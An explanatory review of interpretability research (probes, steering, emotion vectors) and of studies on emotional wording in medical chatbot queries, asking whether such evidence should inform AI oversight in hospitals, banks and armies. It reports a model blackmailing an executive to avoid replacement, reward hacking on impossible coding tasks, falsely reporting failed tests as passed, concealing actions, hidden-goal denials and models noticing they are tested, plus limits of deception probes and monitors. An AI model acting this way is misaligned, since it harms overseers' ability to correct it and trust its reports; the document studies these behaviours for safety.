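# Whether uncertainty about AI inner states should change oversight in medicine, finance and the military

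## The question and the terms it depends on

Large language models are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to write, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks with software tools. Developers choose how a model learns, but the finished model contains internal patterns that nobody put there deliberately. Researchers have found some that resemble emotions and some that resemble goals, but they cannot yet reliably say what these patterns are or when they matter.

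Suppose a hospital has a model that turns consultations into notes, a bank has one that reviews loan applications, and an army has one that proposes targets. Each model passed its tests, but engineers also have a reading from inside each one that they can't fully interpret, perhaps a pattern that accompanied deception in a laboratory. Each institution keeps a risk file, which an official consults when deciding whether to use the system and under what limits. While uncertain about the model's inner states, each institution must decide whether to include the reading in that file.

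A risk assessment informs a decision by estimating how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. So the answer depends on what the official can learn from the reading about likelihood or severity, which depends on how researchers obtain such readings.

### How researchers read a model's internals

While a model processes an input, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. These carry a great deal of information about the computation, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) observes that in raw form they are opaque to a human reader.

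An inner state is a pattern inside a running model that researchers can measure or infer and that may influence what the model does. The two kinds that matter most here are affect-like and goal-like representations. An affect-like representation stands for an emotion concept and can change the model's behaviour as that emotion might change a person's, whether or not the model feels anything. A goal-like representation steers the model towards an outcome across different situations. For example, it might favour getting work marked as finished, whether the work is a computer program or a patient's form.

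Behavioural testing covers only a system's outputs and actions on chosen inputs. Internal evidence comes from the system's activations or from its weights, which are the numbers set during training. Most of the internal evidence in the cases that follow comes from two techniques.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. Researchers record activations from examples that have the property and examples that lack it, train the classifier to tell the two sets apart, and then apply it to new activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, stresses that a successful probe on its own shows only that the information is present. The model may never use it, since activations can contain information from earlier processing that no later step uses.

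Steering tests whether a model uses an internal pattern. Researchers add or remove the pattern while the model runs and watch whether its behaviour changes. In the most common version, they average the activations for each of two contrasting sets of examples, such as requests that the model refuses and requests that it accepts, and take the difference between the averages as a direction, v. They then replace an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. A consistent change in behaviour is evidence that the pattern influences it causally. This is not enough to explain the behaviour, because one intervention can disturb several patterns at once, and a direction that works in one model or task may fail in another.

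### Existence, measurement and influence

People who say they are uncertain about a model's inner states may mean any of three things, and different evidence bears on each.

People may doubt that an AI's inner state exists, or that it deserves its name. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found patterns for emotion concepts in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed by steering that they affect behaviour, and called the result "functional emotions". *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) gives that label only partial support, because human emotions have variable neural signatures whereas the patterns in Claude are consistent and discrete. The patterns also alter output without the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that define emotion in animals and people. This dispute is much more about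 the name than the pattern. The name still matters in practice because an official who finds "desperation" in a risk file will expect desperate conduct, and that expectation needs separate testing.

The uncertainty may instead be about the measurement, since an instrument can miss a state that exists or mistake something else for it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes for deception and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well they worked, far more than the training data or the choice of layer. The study measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single probe improved on the baseline by only 0.032, while matching probes to particular types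 of deception in hindsight improved on it by 0.108. A "deception reading" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which deception the probe learned from and under which instructions. Barez and colleagues also recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels. If that probe does nearly as well, the original probe's accuracy on the real labels shows little about the model.

Another possible doubt is whether the pattern influences the model's behavior, since a probe can correctly read a pattern that has no effect on what the model does. Researchers can test for influence by steering, or by deleting the pattern to see whether performance suffers. If performance doesn't suffer, that is only weak evidence that the pattern has no influence, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

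None of this evidence settles whether models feel anything. Sofroniew and colleagues state that functional emotions "do not imply that LLMs have any subjective experience". To judge reliability, it is enough to know how these functional emotions affect behaviour. If some pattern makes a model cut corners whenever a task keeps failing, the model will cut just as many whether or not it feels anything. A feeling that had no effect on behaviour would raise moral questions but would not change the failure rate.

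### When a reading should count

Internal evidence matters for safety if adding it to the behavioural record changes the estimated chance of failure enough to alter a decision. If F is failure, B the behavioural record and R the internal evidence, then P(F | B, R) and P(F | B) must fall on opposite sides of the threshold at which the official would act differently.

The words "once the behavioural record is known" exclude a good deal, including any probe that flags only models that have already failed their tests. Such a probe is accurate but adds no new information. Two experiments in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) show how much a probe's added value can vary. In one, AI agents worked on ordinary tasks while some also pursued a hidden side task. The best probe detected the side task with an AUROC of 0.987. The best monitor that read only the agents' visible actions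 reached 0.977, so the probe improved detection only slightly.

The other experiment used two models built for the purpose. Both denied having a particular hidden goal; one denial was true and the other was a lie. With the written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell which denials were lies. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. At a fixed threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. This is about as clear a case of added predictive value as one could design. But the researchers could check the probe's results because they knew which model had the goal, and a hospital that buys a model lacks that information. Hollinsworth and colleagues also note that an earlier attempt to use probes in a hidden-goal setting failed, and that some comparisons have favored probes while others have favored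 text monitors.

Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when the flaw is rare. The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that 1% of models that pass their tests have a hidden flaw. A probe catches 90% of the flawed ones (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Among 10,000 models that passed, the results would be these:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total | Share flawed |
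|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15.4% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 | 0.1% |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer directly:

P(flawed | flagged) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

A flagged model is probably sound, but the reading has raised its chance of being flawed from 1% to about 15%. Whether that should keep it out of use depends on how the harm from a flaw compares with the harm from holding the model back. Suppose that holding back the army's targeting model for further study does one unit of harm, and fielding a flawed one does fifty. Holding it back is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw exceeds one in fifty, or 2%, so the army should hold back the flagged model, although it would have fielded it on the test record alone.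 The hospital's note-taking tool is different because a doctor reads its drafts before signing. If a flaw there does only four units of harm, and holding the tool back again does one, the hospital should keep using it at 15%, because the threshold is 25%.

A clean reading can also change the decision. If fielding a flawed weapon caused a loss of 500 units, the threshold would be 0.2%. A model with a 1% chance of being flawed could not go into service on its tests alone, but a clean reading would lower that chance to 0.1%, and the model could then be fielded.

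These estimates are only as reliable as their inputs. If the probe did worse in the hospital than in the laboratory, catching half of the flawed models and wrongly flagging 10% of the sound ones, a flagged model would have about a 5% chance of being flawed. If the probe performed as first supposed but only one model in a thousand had the flaw, that chance would be a little under 2%. The base rate is the hardest figure to obtain, because a hidden flaw is by definition one that the tests missed.

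### Two positions, and what could change

The case for relying on behaviour is that patients, borrowers and soldiers are harmed by what a system does, and testing measures that directly. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices already base decisions on estimates from tests and safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Readings of a system's internals, by contrast, change with the wording of a prompt, and officials cannot weigh readings that nobody can interpret. Some support for this view comes from researchers who study internals. Barez and colleagues accept the use of probes for early detection and triage, but consider it inappropriate to judge a model's safety from probe results. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious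 reverse-engineering in favour of solving specific problems and measuring whether the methods helped.

The case for looking inside a model is that tests cover a limited set of situations, and some flaws do not show up in the results. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a model that hides a property during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it, so more tests of the same kind cannot separate the two. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares testing for deceit from outside to asking people whether they are terrorists. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he also argues that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because nobody can set firm limits on its errors. Barez and colleagues describe more ordinary weaknesses in testing: test questions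 leak into training data, models pass by using shortcuts that fail in new conditions, and a model that changes after release is no longer the one that passed. Some models can also tell when they are being tested. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports growing concern at Anthropic that outputs and written reasoning will reveal fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

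The two sides are closer than this suggests. Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural evidence is enough to bound bias or to show that a capability is present, but not to show that something is absent, such as a hidden objective or a disposition to deceive. In response to the comparison with aircraft, they say that physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet, and that advanced AI has no similar limits. They would revise their view if testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence, or if internal methods separated sound models from flawed ones no better than good tests do. Amodei, though enthusiastic, thought it too early for governments to mandate internal examinations, since it was unclear what a law should require companies to do. So the disagreement is largely empirical, and it depends on how much a given use relies on something being absent.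 The army's decision relies on that heavily, and the hospital's much less, as long as a doctor really reads the notes.

An institution that has put a reading in the file can still choose among several responses. It could run more tests in the situations where the suspected pattern would do damage, which does not require settling how to interpret the pattern. It could monitor activations while the model is in use, though buyers of closed commercial models often lack access to them. It could confine the model to narrower work, which limits the severity of a failure even when the likelihood of failure is unknown. It could add human review, which helps to the extent that the reviewer has the time and knowledge to notice errors. Or it could change nothing, which is the right response when the reading leaves the estimate unchanged or moves it too little to affect the decision.

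## Experiments on emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most extensive study of emotion-like representations comes from Anthropic, which examined its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in April 2026. Sofroniew and colleagues studied why the model sometimes writes as if it were pleased or alarmed, and whether the cause also affects safety-relevant behaviour. They had some reason to expect that it would. A model learns to predict human writing, and representing the writer's emotion helps it do so, because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Developers later train the model to play a helpful assistant, but they can't specify its behaviour in every situation, and it may fill the gaps with what it learned about people.

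### Extracting 171 emotion vectors

An emotion vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents one emotion concept. The researchers began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding". For each word, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories about a character experiencing that emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics. They read 300 of the stories to check that the emotion came through. Then they fed the stories into the model and recorded its activations. They averaged these over each story from the 50th token (a word or piece of a word) onwards, because the emotion should be apparent by then.

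Averaging over all the stories for an emotion e gives a list of numbers, m_e. Much of it has nothing to do with e, because any story about people would produce it. So the researchers subtracted m̄, the mean across all the emotions:

v_e = m_e − m̄

The result can still reflect incidental features of the text. To remove these, they ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the directions p₁, p₂ and so on along which those activations varied most, taking enough of them to account for half the variance. They then took out the part of v_e that lay along those directions:

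v_e (cleaned) = v_e − Σ (v_e · p_k) p_k

To detect an emotion at some point in a new text, the researchers measured how far the model's activations pointed along the cleaned vector, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Because the method finds whatever separates stories about desperation from the rest, the desperation vector could partly represent the debts and deadlines common in such stories. Critics later raised this possibility.

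### Checking what the vectors track

One check used prompts in which a user reports taking Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, with only the dose changed. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, measured just before the model's reply. In a variant, the user feels great, has no more pain and wants more tablets. The "terrified" vector was still more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, though only in the later layers, where the model has combined the number with its context. Since this user is cheerful, the vector was evidently tracking the danger rather than the user's mood.

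The researchers also checked the emotion vectors against the model's preferences. They wrote a list of 64 activities and had the model choose between the two in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They then converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activation of the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity correlated with that activity's score at r = 0.71. For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74.

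To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, the researchers steered it with 35 of them, adding a vector while the model read half of the activities but not the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after a gain of 212 points and about 15% after a loss of 303. A vector's steering effect closely followed its original correlation (r = 0.85 across the 35 vectors). This is good evidence that the vectors influence the model's choices, but the questions were hypothetical, and the added vector was half the average size of the activations.

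### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The more worrying results come from tests of misconduct. In one, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, amplifying "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero. Anthropic's summary describes steering with the two vectors separately, so amplifying "desperate" alone may have produced the 72% rate.

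Sofroniew and colleagues measured the 22% blackmail rate on an early snapshot of the model that Anthropic never released, and the released version rarely behaves this way. Not every emotion had a simple effect. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail.

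In the tests of reward hacking, which means passing a task's checks without doing the task, the model had to write programs under requirements it could not meet legitimately, such as adding up a list of numbers impossibly fast. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failure, peaked as the model considered a shortcut that worked only on the test cases, and fell once the shortcut passed. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. According to one secondary account, the cheating rate under "desperate" steering ranged from about 5% to about 70%.

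When the researchers suppressed "calm", the model cheated more often, and its text contained capitalised outbursts. Amplifying "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but the model's written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. In those cases, a supervisor watching the text for signs of strain would have seen none. A test of whether the program really worked would still have caught the cheating, so this result is stronger evidence against relying on a model's written reasoning than against behavioural testing in general.

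*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reports that steering the model towards "loving" increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with people when they are wrong. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* adds "happy" and "calm". Neither account gives rates. Steering towards "calm" also reduced blackmail and cheating, so an attempt to make a model safer this way could make it more likely to agree with a doctor's mistaken diagnosis.

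### What the researchers deny

Sofroniew and colleagues say their results do not show subjective experience. They also found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the model's neural activity. The vectors instead track the emotion relevant to the passage the model is reading or about to write. When a user's emotion differed from the one a reply called for, readings at the end of the user's message and just before the reply were almost unrelated (r = 0.11). The reading just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content better than the earlier reading did (r = 0.87 against 0.59). The model could still keep track of an emotion over a long conversation by looking back at earlier passages and reconstructing the emotion each time.

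The same vectors represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in a story. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector first became active while the model was reading the executive's pleading emails, and only later as it weighed its own options. A hospital's note-taking model could therefore give a high "desperate" reading only because a patient was desperate. Such a reading would be useful in a risk file only if it came with the passage that produced it. It also isn't comparable to the "anxiety" scores that researchers get by giving chatbots questionnaires, because those scores measure outputs.

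### Replications in open models

Anthropic built the vectors, chose the scenarios and judged the results for a model that it sells. It had access that outsiders lack, but also an interest in how the findings looked. Outside researchers cannot directly repeat the work because Claude's weights are private and Anthropic released neither the code nor the stories. Others have instead rebuilt the method for open models, whose weights anyone can download.

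Most follow-up studies tested how the emotion vectors are arranged. In Claude, the main direction of variation among the 171 vectors ran from fear to joy and matched human ratings of pleasantness, or valence (r = 0.81). Another direction tracked intensity, or arousal (r = 0.66). In the closest replication, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) generated 205,200 new stories with Claude and ran them through Google's Gemma 2 27B. The valence result replicated (r = 0.72). The arousal correlation reached 0.67, but only with the full set of emotions and in the later layers, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found valence correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models, while the arousal results depended on which model had written the stories.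 *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar arrangement in three more models.

The arrangement is therefore not unique to Claude. But it may be less informative than it looks, since Hollowell found much of it already present in the fixed numbers that a model assigns to each token before any processing. It is also a poor guide to behaviour. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared twelve small models and found that Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 arranged 21 emotions in nearly the same way (a correlation of 0.81) but behaved in almost opposite ways on tests of compliance. Jeong also found that changing details of the extraction procedure, such as the number of prompts and the choice of layer, could reduce the agreement between two readings of the same model to about 0.02. An official who received emotion readings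 from two suppliers would need to know that both had used the same procedure before comparing them.

Tests of whether emotion representations influence behavior have given more mixed results. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering moved all nine of its models in the expected direction. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the effects on reasoning, safety and multi-step tasks did not simply grow with the strength of an emotion, and that some emotions improved both capability and safety. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) studied two small Qwen models and found that probes using only eight emotion directions could tell positive from negative tweets about 90% of the time. Yet the models depended very little on those directions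 for that task. Removing them lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2.5 percentage points more than removing random directions of matched size, and on film reviews the difference was not statistically significant.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) report the closest outside test of the misconduct results. They built a "task badness" vector from stories in which everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They then used the vector to steer three open models on coding tasks, most of which had no honest solution. The table compares their results with those of Anthropic's blackmail test, though steering strength differs between rows.

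| Model and test | Unsteered | Pattern amplified | Pattern suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (early snapshot), blackmail | 22% | 72% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, first impossible coding task | 97% | – | 39% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, second impossible coding task | 41% | 87% | – |
| Gemma-4-31B, impossible coding task | 42% | 56% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, solvable problems with a forbidden answer function | 18.7% | 16.5% | 4.0% |

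In Qwen, suppressing "desperation" on the first task reduced cheating only to 64%, a smaller effect than suppressing task badness had, while a random vector had no effect. In GPT-OSS, amplifying the pattern did not increase cheating. Gemma did not respond to steering in another test, where the instructions left it unclear whether copying a competitor's work was forbidden. The general finding therefore holds outside Anthropic, but whether the effect appears, and how large it is, depends on the model and the task. A hospital could not assume that a result from Claude applied to a product built on another model.

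### Whether emotion words mislead

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the emotion vectors may track the model's situation, such as how many options remain or whether anyone is watching. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would also pick up some information about the situations in them. "Desperate" would then be a rough label for having no legitimate options left.

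Peiris cites Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model, steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions during computer tasks and steering towards negative ones reduced them, whereas a rise in the negative emotion of desperation preceded reward hacking. When the model tried to prove something unprovable, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented an incorrect proof. This fits the situational reading, because the model had moved from being stuck to presenting finished work. One could reply that different emotions lead to different kinds of misconduct, as they do in people, but Peiris objects that a theory that flexible is hard to refute.

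*Breaking Bad* offers some evidence against Peiris's view. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split their vector into a part that 53 emotion directions could account for and a remainder that mostly concerned the task. Suppressing the emotional part reduced Qwen's cheating from 97% to 33%, while suppressing the remainder reduced it only to 70%. This doesn't refute Peiris, since the emotion directions might also carry information about situations. Peiris proposes a more decisive test on episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoders, which separate activations into many distinct features, and found features for concealment and strategic manipulation, but it didn't report readings from the emotion vectors. If those vectors stay flat during the episodes, a monitor built on them would miss deliberate concealment.

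Williams, a philosopher, accepts that the research has found internal states that affect behaviour, but argues that it has not separated emotion from related things such as preferences, value judgements and role-play. In The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust thinks another word would probably cause less confusion than "emotion", but concedes that a better one is hard to find. Anthropic has not always been careful with its wording. Chris Olah, a co-founder who also worked on the study, has spoken publicly of "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", which is much bolder than the paper. A risk file that uses an emotion word should also record which stories researchers derived the pattern from and what happened when they steered it.

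### From the laboratory to deployment

Williams remarks that nobody would want a system prone to something like panic in a hospital or in military decision support. Whether a model is *prone* to such a state depends on how often the state occurs, and steering can't show that. Let F be a failure and H the event that the pattern runs high. Then

P(F) = P(F | H) × P(H) + P(F | not H) × P(not H)

Steering provides evidence about P(F | H), the chance of failure when the pattern is high, but only in scenarios designed to make failure tempting. It doesn't estimate P(H), the chance that the pattern is high, which depends on the work the hospital or bank gives the model. The pattern can also occur harmlessly. During one long coding session, "desperate" became active when Claude noticed that it was using up its allotted computation, and it decided to be more efficient.

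Even the estimate of P(F | H) is doubtful, because steering changes the activations much more than ordinary use does. In the ten turns before Qwen cheated, the task badness pattern rose naturally from 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the activations. The steering that produced the large changes in the table was 25% of that size. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues estimate that the steering was about ten times as large as the natural change, and conclude that natural variation in the pattern probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

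This matters for a proposal by Sofroniew and colleagues that developers monitor emotion vectors during use, as an early warning that prompts closer scrutiny of the model's outputs. In Qwen, 73% of the runs that never cheated at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. Suppose that 10% of runs on hard tasks end in cheating, and that an alarm set at that level catches all of them but also goes off in 73% of the honest runs. After an alarm, the estimated chance of cheating would rise only from 10% to about 13%, which would change hardly any decisions. The change within a run was more informative, separating cheating from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.77, so a monitor would need to follow each task over time. This might not work in other models, because in GPT-OSS the pattern was as high in honest failures as in runs that cheated.

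Suppressing the pattern can cause other problems. When the researchers doubled the suppression in Qwen, cheating stopped, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after receiving a message that it had failed. A bank that looked only at the rate of cheating would have judged this the safest version of the model. A solvable version of the task did not reveal the problem either, because there the model was right to believe that it had passed. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues recommend evaluating such interventions on tasks where success depends on noticing failure. They had reason to design this behavioural test because of the internal evidence.

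Some emotional effects also appear without steering, and ordinary testing can find them. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) reports that emotional context with no hostile intent can alter parts of how AI agents make a series of decisions. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) used behavioural evaluations to find expressions of distress in Google's Gemma and Gemini models but not in other model families. Training on 280 pairs of preferred and rejected answers then reduced Gemma's highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss of capability. That result is strong, but it measures only what the model expresses. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place, and their steered model cheated without sounding desperate. A hospital that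 bought a model repaired this way would still need to test whether it cut corners when a task kept failing.

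## Emotional language in medical conversations with AI

People often write to chatbots about their health when they are frightened or in pain. A hospital needs to know whether fear in a message changes the chatbot's advice. It can test this by varying the way a patient writes and comparing the answers, so it may not need emotion vectors. Researchers have made many such comparisons since 2025, and their results seem at first to conflict. Some found that emotion made almost no difference, while others found large effects.

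### GPT-4 and the anxiety questionnaire

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (March 2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues described an early experiment that did not involve medical advice. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a questionnaire that measures how anxious a person feels at the moment. The person rates 20 statements, such as "I am tense", from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much so"), so totals run from 20 to 80. In people, a total of up to 37 indicates little or no anxiety, and 45 or more indicates high anxiety.

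GPT-4 averaged 30.8 when it received only the questionnaire. When the researchers put a first-person account of a traumatic event before every statement, the average across five such accounts was 67.8, ranging from 61.6 for a car accident to 77.2 for a military story. Adding a relaxation exercise after the account lowered the average to 44.4. An exercise that GPT-4 had written for chatbots lowered the scores most, to an average of 35.6.

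The University of Zurich's announcement, *ChatGPT on the Couch?* (UZH News), presented this as a chatbot responding to therapy. Ben-Zion and colleagues were more careful, and described "state anxiety" as a metaphor for GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's prompt included an account of an ambush, and its training text contains many descriptions of how people feel after such events. It could therefore output "very much so" without any internal pattern that resembles anxiety. A model that has such a pattern could also output "not at all", for instance because its developers had trained it to deny having feelings.

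Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, tested whether text alone could explain the scores. They showed the trauma stories and relaxation exercises to three models from other developers and asked what a healthy adult would score after reading them. All three predicted the rise and fall and their approximate size. We therefore cannot tell from GPT-4's scores whether it was in an anxious state or was continuing the text in a predictable way. The forecasts don't rule out such a state either, since a model that had one might give the same answers. Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on four newer models and found the same rise and fall in all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell further after the relaxation texts than any of the forecasts, which they treat as a reason to study that model's internals, not as evidence of a state.

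Ben-Zion and colleagues did not check whether GPT-4's medical advice got worse as its anxiety score rose, and they left the effect on medical decisions to future research. This is the more serious gap for a hospital, though a hospital can check the advice for errors directly.

### Changing the emotion but not the facts

To look for them, a tester writes each case twice, with the same symptoms, history and test results, but expresses emotion in only one version. For n cases, the average effect of the emotion is

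Δ = (1/n) Σ [Y_i(emotional) − Y_i(neutral)]

where Y_i is the outcome for case i, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Each case serves as its own control, so hard cases cannot distort the comparison. The tester also needs to run each version several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently.

Emotional language can change individual answers even when its average effect on accuracy is near zero. If it turned five of 100 answers from right to wrong and another five from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same, but ten patients would have received different advice. A good test therefore also counts how many answers changed.

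In April 2026, Zhao, Yang and colleagues reported in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* that emotional wording had very little effect on models' answers. They put a short sentence expressing happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger before questions from six benchmarks, and gave the questions to Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, accuracy stayed close to the baseline for all six emotions. Stronger wording, such as "extremely afraid" instead of "afraid", made little further difference. In a check on 219 of the questions with Qwen, sentences written by people had much the same effect as sentences written by GPT-4o. Answers varied most on a benchmark about social situations, but no emotion consistently helped or harmed performance.

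This added only a little emotion to the prompt. A typical sentence was "I am absolutely furious about this situation!", followed by an exam question in a clinician's voice, whereas a frightened patient's emotion usually runs through the whole account. Zhao and colleagues found a hint that this difference matters when they tested DeepSeek on school arithmetic. It solved 94.97% of the problems without an emotional sentence and between 94.62% and 95.42% with one in front, but only 88.36% to 93.47% when they paraphrased the problem.

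In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in three voices: a clinical one, that of a patient under financial strain, and that of a patient who talks about family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. Twelve open models were on average 9.6 percentage points less accurate with the patients' voices. In one case of frontotemporal dementia, eight of 11 models chose the right answer when the clinical version contained the words "no hallucinations". When the patient said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", eight of 11 diagnosed Lewy body dementia, which typically involves visual hallucinations.

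These voices differed in more than emotion, and the patients' versions were over twice as long, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fear. It suggests that tests that add one sentence to an exam question understate the effect of real patients' language. Singh and colleagues also found a partial remedy without examining any activations. When a model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical note and then answered from the note, the gap halved. However, the model sometimes invented plausible details in the note, and it was told to leave out emotion, which would be a poor rule for a psychiatric patient.

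### Open answers and triage

The effect of emotional language also depends on the form of the answer. *MedQA* questions are multiple-choice, unlike the questions patients ask. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, tested both kinds of question, adding sad, angry, happy or desperate text before or after them. They used two small open models, each in its original form and in two retrained versions. Accuracy on MedQA changed by no more than four points. Accuracy on open-ended medical reasoning fell in five of the six versions. The original Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 43% to 29%, and sometimes referred the patient to a crisis service without answering the medical question.

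Larger models may be steadier. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the open answers. All six versions tested scored higher on a measure of honesty when the user was emotional, so a hospital that filtered emotion out of messages could lose that benefit.

A set of stress tests from June 2026 found that emotion could push leading models in opposite directions. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave seven models 40 pairs of cases in which one version contained phrases such as "I am absolutely terrified". They scored how well each model extracted the clinical facts:

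score = recall × purity / log₁₀(tokens + 1)

Recall is the share of true facts that the model found, and purity is the share of its extracted facts that were true. GPT-5's score fell by 39% on the emotional versions, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 39.7% and DeepSeek's by 24.9%.

These figures warrant caution. Recall and purity cannot exceed 1, so under this formula a 100-token answer could not score above 0.5, yet the published scores for GPT-5 are 6.53 and 3.98. The calculation must include some scaling that the formula omits. The score also penalises length, so an answer that grew from 100 to 200 tokens because the model added sympathy would lose 13% of its score even if it missed no facts. Shen and colleagues nevertheless recommend Gemini 3 Pro for psychiatric intake based on this test, though 40 cases written at one institution and scored by a model are limited evidence for that recommendation.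 Their most striking safety result, that GPT-5 reversed 27% of its correct judgements, comes from a separate test in which patients contradicted their laboratory results, and does not concern emotion.

Emotion can be a medical fact, but all these designs assume that the emotional version leaves the medical facts unchanged. Panic, for example, may be a symptom, and a good doctor might respond to it. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by having doctors judge the rewritten cases too. Doctors and models decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the majority of doctors 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors did. When the rewriting made patients sound more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by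 10.11 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.91.

To check that the rewriting had not changed the medical content, Gourabathina and colleagues then looked only at cases where the doctors' majority decision stayed the same. Across four kinds of rewriting, including changes to the patient's gender, the doctors' accuracy changed by 0.8 points on average, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and Qwen's by 13.0. These are older models, and because the rewrites mixed emotion with slang, it is unclear how much of the fall came from emotion. But the comparison with doctors is an advance because it gives hospitals a standard for how much change is reasonable.

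### Advice on a finely balanced decision

An unruptured brain aneurysm is a weak, bulging spot on an artery. Surgeons can clip it or fill it with coils, but treatment has its own risks, and specialists often prefer to watch and wait. For *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) gave 67 real cases from an Australian hospital service to ChatGPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each case had four versions: a clinician's description, a neutral account in the patient's voice, and two copies of that account, one ending with a fear of treatment and the other with a fear of leaving the aneurysm alone. Each model answered every version five times, for a total of 4,020 answers.

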